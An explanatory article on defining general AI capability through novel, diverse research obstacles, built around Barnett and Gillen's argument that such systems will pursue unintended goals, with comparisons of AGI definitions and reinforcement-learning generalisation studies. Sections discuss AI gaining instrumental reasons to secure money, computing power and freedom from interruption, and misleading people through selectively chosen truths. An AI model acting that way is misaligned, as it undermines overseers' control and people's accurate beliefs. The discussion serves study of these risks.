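# Novel and Diverse Obstacles in Research Tasks as a Test of General AI Capability

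## What makes a research task novel and diverse

Some researchers use the novelty and diversity of a task's obstacles to identify tasks that require general ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An obstacle, or subproblem, is a problem that must be solved to complete a larger task, such as a calculation for which no method exists, a missing measurement, or a delivery of steel that fails inspection. An obstacle is novel to the degree that it differs from what a system's developers trained it to do, and a task is diverse to the degree that its obstacles require different skills. Large research projects rank high on both, so some writers define powerful AI by the ability to complete such a project.

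Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen set out this requirement in detail in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024). They wrote it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves. Their main thesis is that AI systems able to do large-scale science will pursue goals nobody intended, with catastrophic results, if developers build them with current methods. Their account of research tasks is the first step towards that thesis. Readers can accept it and still reject the later steps, which Barnett and Gillen ask doubters to treat as conditional claims.

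The projects they have in mind would occupy many people for several years. Their recurring example is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that designed and produced the atomic bomb in three years. They also mention the Apollo Program, the Human Genome Project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a cure for cancer, on which thousands of people have already spent decades.

### The four properties of a hard task

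Barnett and Gillen use "hard task" only for tasks that have a large search space and are outcome-oriented, novel and diverse. Many tasks that people find difficult, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, are not hard tasks in this sense.

A task's search space is the set of all courses of action open to whoever attempts it. A hard task takes many actions, and only a tiny share of the possible sequences succeed. A project with ten options at each of fifty steps has 10^50 possible courses, so blind trial and error will not find a good one. Chess also has a large search space, so this property alone does not set research apart from games.

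A task is outcome-oriented when the person who sets it has to describe the result because nobody yet knows the steps. This is a matter of degree. A recipe that specifies every movement leaves the baker little to work out, a request for a cake leaves more, and a request for a cure for cancer leaves nearly everything. For the cure, Barnett and Gillen suggest the success criterion of a medical intervention that can remove all the cancer cells in a patient's body and leave the patient otherwise unharmed. This criterion can be stated without knowing how to begin the research.

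Barnett and Gillen call a task novel if the system has to do things its developers did not initially train it to do, and diverse if success takes a wide range of skills. They usually discuss the two properties together because research obstacles are hard to predict and often unlike earlier ones. The properties are distinct, though, and the Manhattan Project shows how each arises.

The Manhattan Project's goal, a working atomic bomb, was easy to state, but the route to it was unknown. Barnett and Gillen name three obstacles. Physicists needed to evaluate integrals too complicated for existing techniques, which led to Monte Carlo methods, a new family of techniques that estimate a quantity by averaging over many random samples. (These methods actually came slightly later. Stanislaw Ulam had the idea at Los Alamos in 1946, when the bomb already existed.) The Project also needed a mathematical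 theory of how shockwaves move through matter, and designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate one form of uranium from another. These obstacles were novel because no course could have taught the methods before someone invented them. They were also diverse, since a person who excels at numerical computation, the physics of fluids or mechanical engineering has only a modest head start on the other two.

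Practical obstacles count as well. A researcher may have to sort through a messy dispute about which data are real before choosing the next experiment. Someone who lacks a skill must learn it or find a way to work without it. Money may be the limit one month and a colleague's time the next. In one of Barnett and Gillen's examples, the designer of a fusion rocket has to do necessary work outside physics, such as testing the steel and, if the results are bad, renegotiating with the producer or finding another one. Much of the work also has to happen in order because early discoveries change the later steps, so adding people can shorten such a project only up to a point.

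They also give the example of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They expect it to require new mathematics, in which one model builds on another, together with large experiments to test the theory and software engineering on the scale of today's biggest AI models. They say that this is an expectation and that their wider argument does not depend on it.

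A great deal of useful work lacks these properties. Barnett and Gillen give the example of relatively simple code. A program that sorts a customer list by postcode may save hours each week, but the programmer can predict roughly how the work will go, and thousands of similar programs exist to learn from. They grant that an AI system can be good at such work, economically valuable, and safe, but they think it could not greatly speed up research because it would lack skills such as designing new experiments, developing theories from data, or inventing concepts to frame a problem. They also point out that programming can start to resemble research when a programmer has to invent a data structure to suit an unusual set of constraints, or trace a fault that turns out to be in the hardware.

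Barnett and Gillen then define powerful AI as a program that can perform hard tasks autonomously. They chose this definition so that they could infer what such a system must be like from the demands of the tasks, without knowing its design. They also assume that once such systems exist, people will try to use them for these tasks. The system need not be superintelligent or plan ideally in every situation. They count dramatically speeding up human work as "doing" a task, with a factor of thirty as the yardstick.

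The drawback of this approach is vagueness. The definition doesn't quantify "large", "wide" or "novel", and Barnett and Gillen say that difficulty falls on a spectrum, using the Manhattan Project and similar efforts as reference points. Two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

### Training distribution and generalisation

Whether an obstacle is novel depends on what a system has encountered before, so understanding novelty requires some idea of how AI systems acquire their abilities. Modern systems learn from examples rather than from rules written for each task. Developers run a program with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, on many examples and adjust the weights until its outputs improve. The training distribution is the range of examples and situations the system learned from, including how common each kind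 was.

Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those in training. Suppose a system has learned addition from a million sums of three-digit numbers. If it correctly answers a three-digit sum it hasn't seen, it has generalised within its training distribution. Ten-digit sums lie outside that distribution, and proving that the order of the numbers never matters lies further outside it. Generalisation can extend well beyond the training task. OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text, and the model then did well at other language tasks without specific training for them.

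It is not always clear how far a system has generalised. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned by playing against itself and then faced opponents with other styles of play. One can describe this as a single task, or as two tasks with successful generalisation from the first to the second, and nothing in the program determines which description is right.

Barnett and Gillen argue that novel science must take a system outside its training distribution. A system trained without any French would have to learn the language before it could write in it, and the same goes for differential calculus. Developers could have supplied material on French or calculus, but they often cannot do the same for research, because some of the facts and methods a project needs do not exist until the project produces them. In January 2024, Barnett and Gillen judged that language models such as GPT-4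 were useful mainly for tasks close to their training distribution, and that the models' goal-directed behaviour broke down relatively often when they met new obstacles. That judgement is now almost three years old and concerns even older models.

Barnett and Gillen offer only a rough scale, in a footnote, for how far an obstacle is from the training distribution. Copying training data is at the bottom, discovering previously unseen strategies in the board game Go is higher up, and inventing special relativity from scratch is at the top. They say that the scale is intuitive and that they have not defined it precisely.

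Even so, the scale is informative, partly because its middle step shows that a task can have considerable novelty without any diversity. A program that finds a new strategy in Go does so within a single game, with fixed rules and a clear winner, and needs no second skill. The reverse also happens. An assistant that books travel, reconciles accounts and drafts letters uses many skills but may never face a problem that its developers' data did not cover.

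Novelty depends on the date, which complicates the top of the scale. Special relativity was new in 1905, but a language model trained on modern physics textbooks that derives the theory on request may be doing something closer to the bottom of the scale. Similarly, part of what was novel for the Manhattan Project's scientists at Los Alamos would be routine for a present-day system, which can learn about Monte Carlo methods from any text on numerical computing. The diversity of the project's work has shrunk much less. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is one attempt to replace this kind of intuition with a quantity.

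### How other definitions treat the same systems

The hard-task definition is one of several definitions of general ability in a machine, and their differences are clearest when they are applied to particular systems. Three such systems are a chess engine, a theorem prover (a program that searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check each line) and a general office agent (an AI system that works through documents, spreadsheets and email for a user).

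The chess engine does not meet Barnett and Gillen's definition, because all the obstacles it faces are of one kind. It does meet parts of the definition, since chess has an enormous search space and the player knows what checkmate is without knowing the moves that will bring it about. The engine may even find new strategies. The theorem prover comes closer, since the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is on Barnett and Gillen's own list of large scientific projects. But they also expect a mathematical AI to explain very complicated results to people, perhaps by devising a new formalism that lets readers use their intuitions, and a prover that produces only formal proofs does not do this. The office agent, by contrast, handles many kinds of tasks, but whether it qualifies depends on what it does when a project goes beyond its training.

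#### A score over all environments

The most mathematical of the alternatives is older than today's AI systems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to one phrase: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

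Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess.

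V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, to keep the sums finite. E is the infinite set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. The large sigma adds up the agent's results across E.

The weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity because generally no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter defend this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.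 Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that reasons well should do best, on average, in a world where simple patterns are more common.

This measure rewards diversity because it sums performance across environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, earns a very high reward in chess, but chess carries a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment, so Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence "very low". A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations would outscore it. By the same reasoning, a theorem prover that accepts only formal statements would score near the bottom. The office agent's score is hard to predict because it would depend on how well the agent learns the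 rules of small, unfamiliar games from rewards alone, which has little to do with office work. Legg and Hutter are unsure even how people would score, since human brains specialise in handling human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

The formula accounts less well for novelty. Legg and Hutter say that intelligence lies in coping with situations one could not wholly anticipate. They note that Kasparov would remain formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. Yet the formula has no term for training, so an agent gets the same credit for a good policy whether it learned the policy on the spot or its builders installed it. The weights also shrink so fast as environments become more complex that a finite list of simple environments carries nearly all of the total. Builders could in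 principle prepare an agent for most of what counts, and it would only have to recognise which environment it was in. The same weighting gives large research projects almost no influence on the score. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another has less than a 10^30th of its weight, and any environment that resembles the Manhattan Project would take far more than 100 extra bits.

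*Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence but doesn't provide a test for it, since no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test from the definition, which they described as "not straightforward". The weighting is also disputed in principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Complex research counts for so little because of that appeal to simplicity.

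#### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because the economy already provides a list of tasks and a price for each. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit it with considering only what a system can do, not how it does it. But they object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value, and that a system might be capable of valuable work that nobody lets it do, for legal or ethical reasons.

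Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the attempts to make that condition usable. According to press reports in December 2024, the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In October 2025, they gave the decision to a panel of independent experts. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April make its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. A profit threshold is measurable, but a company could reach it by selling one very popular service that meets no novel obstacles.

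The word "most" in the charter creates a similar gap. Much paid work is routine, so a system could in principle outperform people at most paid work without ever solving a problem unlike those in its training. Conversely, a machine that could only create new sciences would not meet the charter's definition. Neither would the chess engine, since few people are paid to choose chess moves. The theorem prover helps with a small part of the economy, mainly mathematics and software verification. The office agent is the natural candidate for meeting the definition.

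How good a candidate the office agent is depends heavily on the test. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 predominantly digital occupations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks a model's output against a human professional's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model won or tied in roughly 74% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance commissions, such as a 3D model of a ring or an animated advertisement, and counts a project as a success only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, for Anthropic's model Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the leading agent at the benchmark's release less than eight months earlier. The office agent is close to meeting OpenAI's definition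 by the first test but still far from it by the second, although its results there are improving quickly.

Neither figure is strong evidence about hard tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end. Supplying a brief and all the input files removes many of a commission's obstacles before the work begins.

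#### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, built their own definition as a grid of performance and generality. The performance levels run from 0, No AI, through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Exceptional to Superhuman. A Competent system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an Expert system at least as well as the 90th, and an Exceptional system at least as well as the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. On the generality axis, systems are either narrow, meaning they handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning they handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

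The grid classifies a chess engine better than a single score can, because it rates strength separately from breadth. Deep Blue is Exceptional and the modern engine Stockfish is Superhuman, both in the narrow column. Morris and colleagues place no theorem prover, but one that outperformed every mathematician at finding formal proofs would sit beside Stockfish. The office agent belongs in the general column if its range is wide enough, at whatever level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, and wrote that no public system had reached Competent AGI. The agents of 2026 would need a new assessment.

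Diversity is thus half of this definition, but it is measured coarsely. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide generality into five levels according to the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their scheme as an answer to the two-column grid. Morris and colleagues include novelty by calling the learning of new skills a key prerequisite for generality. A system that could not learn would therefore not count as general, however many tasks it had mastered. But the grid does not specify how different the new skills must be from what the system already knows.

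Later work in this line replaces the list of tasks with a list of mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts human psychological tests in ten domains. GPT-4 has a combined score of 27% and GPT-5 has 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the levels from Google DeepMind, also has ten headings, including learning, reasoning, and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). It proposes comparing a system on each ability with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The results would be plotted separately instead of averaged, which keeps a strength in one ability from hiding a weakness in another. The test questions would be private, so that the system cannot have met them in training and memory is not mistaken for ability.

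These schemes use a different comparison group from Barnett and Gillen. Few people in a representative sample of adults could have worked out the theory of shockwaves for the Manhattan Project, and Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would have matched nearly everyone in the sample, but it might still be unable to finish a hard task, because the people who finish such tasks are rare and usually work in large teams.

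## Why novel obstacles call for strategies worked out on the spot

When a system meets an obstacle, it can apply a strategy it learned in training or work one out after seeing the problem. Barnett and Gillen argue that a large research project forces a system to work out most of its strategies as it goes. They also conclude that the system has to learn new facts and skills during the project, and that its behaviour is best described as the pursuit of an outcome. Most experiments that can test parts of this argument date from 2025 and 2026.

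### Storing strategies and computing them

Barnett and Gillen assume, for simplicity, that every strategy takes some computation to find, either in training or in use. Storing strategies in advance makes sense when the same obstacles keep coming back. Many chess programs, for example, keep a table of replies to common openings, but they have to search for a move once the game reaches a position outside the table.

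Research obstacles come back less often because they arise from combinations of circumstances. Suppose that a project involves 1,000 elements, such as materials, instruments, methods and suppliers, and that each obstacle comes from a particular combination of five. The number of possible obstacles is

$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997 \times 996}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 8{,}250{,}291{,}250{,}200$$

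or about 8.25 trillion, and a single project might meet a thousand of them. If each strategy took one second to compute, preparing for every obstacle would take about 260,000 years, while handling the thousand that actually arise would take about 17 minutes. Even if a strategy cost a million times more to compute during the project than in training, waiting would still be over 8,000 times cheaper.

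The example overstates the advantage in some respects. It treats all combinations as equally likely, but in practice a few faults cause most of the trouble, and a sensible designer would store strategies for those. Many users can also share the cost of training one system. Above all, one strategy may cover many combinations. For example, a general procedure for dealing with a bad batch of steel works for any supplier. But the system still has to fit the procedure to each case, which takes computation on the spot. Real systems therefore use both stored strategies and new computation, and they need more computation when a project's elements can combine in more ways.

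Barnett and Gillen also argue that, even with unlimited computation, developers could prepare strategies only for the obstacles they could list, and no list would cover an entirely new class of obstacle. A system that stores a description of the intended result is better equipped to handle a new obstacle, because it can study the obstacle and test possible responses against that description. Competition adds to the difficulty, since opponents look for the strategies that a system has met least often.

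### Learning during the task

A system can build a strategy only from what it knows, and Barnett and Gillen expect it to keep finding gaps in its knowledge during a large research project. Some gaps are missing facts, such as the value of a physical constant or the contents of a machine's operating manual. The system has to notice that a fact is missing, then look it up or plan an experiment to measure it. Other gaps are missing skills, and Barnett and Gillen's main example is the invention of Monte Carlo methods.

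An integral adds up a quantity over a region, and the standard way to estimate one is to evaluate the quantity at points on a grid. With ten points along each variable, a problem with ten variables needs 10^10 evaluations. The Monte Carlo method avoids this growth by using randomly chosen points. Its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, however many variables there are, so ten thousand points bring the error down to about 1% of the quantity's standard deviation. Anyone who wanted to use the method in the 1940s had to invent it or learn it from its inventors, then work out how to produce random numbers and how many samples a given problem needed.

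New knowledge also builds on other new knowledge. Barnett and Gillen describe how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered the way nerve cells carry electrical signals. Biologists had noticed that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to hold an electrode, which let researchers measure the voltage across the cell membrane. They could not have done this in smaller cells. Those measurements led to the discovery of the mechanism. In mathematics, Newton and Leibniz linked integration with differentiation in the 17th century, but Riemann could define integration rigorously only in the 19th, after others had developed the theory of limits. Nobody could have listed everything there was to learn at the start of either project.

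Barnett and Gillen conclude that the system will probably have to direct its own learning. A human supervisor who chose the lessons would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's knowledge, even on lines of research that lead nowhere, so the work would go little faster than human research. At thirty times human speed, the rate they use for comparison, two and a half years of research would take one month, and the supervisor would have about 160 working hours to understand it. Some skills are also hard to recognize as useful until after they are learned, which is why it is difficult to explain the use of mathematics to schoolchildren. The system could tell the supervisor what to train it on, but Barnett and Gillen regard this as self-directed learning with a small safety benefit, since the supervisor could still refuse an obviously harmful lesson.

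This is an argument about speed, and its proponents accept that human direction is safer and suits some tasks. It is also weaker when experiments are slow. If a cell culture takes three weeks to grow, spending an afternoon reviewing the next experiment delays the project very little.

"Learning" can mean two things in a present-day AI system. Training changes the model's weights, which affects everything the model does afterwards. A model can also use new information without any change to its weights if that information is in its context, the text it processes while producing a response. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, can extend this by letting the model write notes to a file and read them days later. Agents have used such notes to work out the rules of games they had never seen.

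Notes are enough for most missing facts. A system that measures a constant and writes it down has learned it for the purposes of the project. Notes are enough for some skills but not others. A system that already understands averages and random numbers could apply Monte Carlo methods immediately after reading a page about them, but a system with no French would not become fluent by reading a page of grammar. Notes are also easier to supervise than changes to the system's weights, because a supervisor can read or delete a note but cannot read a change in billions of weights. Barnett and Gillen's argument requires only that what the system learns affects its later decisions, and either notes or weight changes can achieve that.

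### From overcoming obstacles to pursuing outcomes

A system that works out its own strategies has to judge them by whether they lead to the intended result, because hard tasks are outcome-oriented. Barnett and Gillen infer that a system that reliably succeeds, whatever obstacles turn up, must be able to recognise the actions that lead to that result. An observer can then predict its behaviour better from the intended result than from any list of habits. If the steel for a rocket fails inspection, the observer can expect the system to get usable steel, even if the observer can't tell whether it will renegotiate or change suppliers.

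They call such behaviour consequentialist, and they define a consequentialist goal with the help of mutual information. This quantity, which mathematicians usually measure in bits, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A goal is consequentialist if

$$MI(a_{0..t};\, g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

Here *a* stands for the system's actions up to time *t*, *s* for the state of the world during a short period after that, and *g* for whether the system has achieved the goal. The vertical bar means "given", and ε is a small number. In words, once an observer knows how things turned out, knowing what the system did barely helps them judge whether it succeeded.

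A constraint is a rule about how to act, such as always being kind or following a set procedure. Its condition is the reverse:

$$MI(s_{t..t+k};\, c \mid a_{0..t}, s_{0..t}) \le \epsilon$$

where *c* stands for whether the system obeyed the rule. Once the observer knows the actions and the circumstances in which the system took them, the later outcome adds almost nothing.

Suppose two routes to a cancer treatment are equally likely, only one involves animal experiments, and both end with the same healthy patient and leave no other trace. Seeing the patient is enough to tell whether the goal of curing them was met, so learning the route adds zero bits of information about that. But the patient's condition doesn't show whether a rule against animal experiments was followed. Learning the route answers that yes-or-no question, and because the two routes were equally likely, the answer provides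 exactly one bit.

Most tasks combine outcomes and constraints. A chess player has to deliver checkmate, which is an outcome, and make only legal moves, which is a constraint. Barnett and Gillen expect powerful AI to have constraints too, and they do not claim that it will pursue outcomes perfectly or "by any means necessary". A walking robot that recovers from a gentle push but not from a fall pursues an outcome only approximately, and they think a system with similar limits could still do hard tasks.

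They doubt that simple constraints will hold. A system that is barred from making false statements can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A better rule would forbid it to leave people with less accurate beliefs, but that rule refers to an outcome, so it doesn't fit the definition of a constraint.

One reply accepts all this but denies that it is alarming, because the system's goals might not extend beyond the task. A system could aim to finish a rocket design by June, on a fixed budget, and then stop. The mutual-information condition allows this, because it sets no minimum for the length of the later period or for how much of the world counts as part of its state. Even a system whose only goal is to get one steel sample through inspection on Friday satisfies it. Reliable success over unknown obstacles is therefore evidence that a system pursues a goal during the task,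 but not that the goal outlasts the task.

Barnett and Gillen object that training on behaviour cannot single out bounded goals, though they do not claim that such goals are impossible. A system that stops at the deadline throughout its training may do so because its goal ends there, or because it never had anything to gain by continuing. A novel project leads it to consider courses of action unlike any that training rewarded or penalised. The reply also has a weakness that does not depend on how developers train the system. A goal confined to a project of several years still gives the system reasons to secure money, computing power and freedom from interruption throughout.

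### Broad training and recombination

The argument assumes that obstacles will be novel to the system. Sceptics can question this, because developers now train models on a large part of the world's published text and on huge collections of practice problems, and such broad training may leave nothing novel. Even if a research project requires undiscovered facts, a sceptic can argue that the methods for finding them are familiar. For example, textbooks may already explain how to measure a constant that no one has yet measured.

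A related objection is that new problems only recombine known skills. Monte Carlo methods support this objection, since random sampling and averaging were old techniques in 1946 and the first large electronic computers already existed. The count of 8.25 trillion obstacles also supports it, because a system that understands 1,000 elements and can combine them is equipped for every obstacle. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) contains a similar count. If each of a task's *T* steps can use any of *H* skills, there are *H* to the power *T* possible tasks, or 10^15 for 1,000 skills and five steps. No system could learn that many from scratch one at a time. It would have to learn the simple skills, and then learn from a few examples how to combine them for a particular task.

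If the sceptic is right about recombination, there is still a case for computing strategies on the spot, since choosing five elements out of a thousand and checking whether they work together is that kind of computation. Developers would need to supply the component skills and an ability to combine them, but no separate power of invention. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can supply the ability to combine skills.

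### Two sceptical results from 2025

Most of the relevant experiments concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the model more likely to respond in the ways that earned a reward. This requires no worked solutions, so the model could in principle arrive at strategies that its earlier training never contained. But the update can only strengthen responses that the model already sometimes produces, so some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities.

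Most of the models in these experiments are small, with at most 32 billion weights, and much weaker than the systems that have since solved open problems in mathematics. Their failures therefore do not show the limits of current AI. Small models are useful because researchers can control which tasks they are trained on and, in some cases, all of their training data.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 reflects typical performance, while pass@k with a large *k* indicates which problems a model can solve at all. The trained models did better at pass@1, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models (the versions before training) overtook them on every mathematics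 benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses do not explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend that range. This fits the broad-training objection, since an obstacle is no longer novel to a model that has been given examples of how to overcome it.

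Pass@k is a generous measure, though, because a research team can use the one good attempt out of 128 only if the team can recognise it, and no team can run 128 versions of a slow experiment. Reliability also matters more as obstacles accumulate. If the chances are independent, a system that overcomes each obstacle 26.1% of the time gets through five in a row about once in 830 tries, and one that does so 42.5% of the time gets through about once in 72.

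*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 generators to produce mathematics problems. Its test problems differ from the practice problems in one of three ways, adapted from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. Exploratory problems are harder versions of familiar ones, compositional problems need two skills that the model has practised separately, and transformative problems need a different approach from the one it has practised. For each experiment, a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family practised on 1,000 problems.

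The model did best on the exploratory problems. In logic puzzles, it started at 30% accuracy and gained 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and 53 on harder puzzles. The corresponding gains in geometry were 31 and 8 points. The model did much worse at combining skills. Practice raised its score on rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but its scores on problems that combined two practised skills mostly rose by only a few points, and its score on those that combined common factors with polynomial roots did not rise at all.

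On the transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In one family, the model practised on cubic equations that a solver can crack by listing the fractions that might be roots and trying each. The test contained equations such as

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

which has no root of that kind. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in *t*⁵, and the rest takes a few lines. Practice could even do harm. The base model already solved 70% of the transformative problems about the rank of a matrix, and training on the conventional method cut this by 30 points.

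### Problems beyond the base model's reach

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which featured heavily in the models' earlier training. A fairer test of novelty uses problems that the base model cannot solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based such problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and wrote new families of puzzles, so neither could have appeared in any model's training data. On one family, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved nothing in 128 attempts.

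Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on this family because the model never solved a puzzle and so never received a reward. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for a while, based on how many test cases each program passed, and then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, reaching nearly 100% on test puzzles it had not practised on. The same method failed on a harder family, where the model never produced a complete solution. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, but here people had to design a reward for partly correct programs. In research, such a reward is seldom available for an obstacle that nobody has met before.

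Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that these two teams got such different results because of how far the problems were from the earlier training. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. It consisted of arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations, and the researchers accepted an answer only if every step was correct. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems in that range. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the range, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points, and the gains extended to problems with up to 20 operations. Using problems that were far too hard did not produce comparable gains.

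They also tested how much prior exposure a model needs to use its skills in a new setting, such as doing the same arithmetic in a story about teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When simple problems in the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of a model's training, reinforcement learning did not carry its skills over. When they made up 1%, it did, even for the hardest problems. This supports much of the broad-training objection, because a small share of simple examples prepared the models for much harder problems. It also shows how the objection can fail, since models with fewer of these examples did not transfer their skills.

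In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed a model forming new procedures. They trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. With the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", for example, the string "bae" turns into "bc" and then into "a". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions exceeded its output limit, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused the merged steps on later problems.

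The team repeated the experiment with a Qwen model that simplified logical circuits. The starting model rarely solved the over-long problems in 1,024 attempts. At four rising levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems, with 16 attempts each. It also correctly used a shortcut on seven of the nine circuits where the researchers checked for it, though nobody had taught it the shortcut and training had never required it.

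These procedures were new to the models but consisted entirely of familiar steps. Reinforcement learning did not reliably produce the merged steps when the letter model's earlier training had shown it isolated simplifications instead of sequences of them. The results therefore favour the sceptics' view of where new strategies come from, but also show a model building strategies that it practically never produced before.

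Not every experiment of this kind produces new procedures. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both ways, then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning. Models that knew one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%, depending on the method, while models that knew both exceeded 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. None developed a new method. Incentives may explain the difference from the letter experiment. A model with one method could still earn rewards on many of the arithmetic problems, whereas the output limit in the letter experiment made the old procedure useless on the hardest strings.

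### Combining skills and changing strategy

Later results on combining skills were more favourable than those in *OMEGA*. In a second experiment with their programming problems, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of a bouncing ball. The model practised features such as gravity or a moving container separately, and then had to combine pairs of them. For several of these pairs, its success rate rose from close to zero before training to 60 to 70% afterwards. The researchers' explanation is that a programmer can often combine two simulations by joining their parts, while the mathematical problems required the solver to fuse two lines of reasoning.

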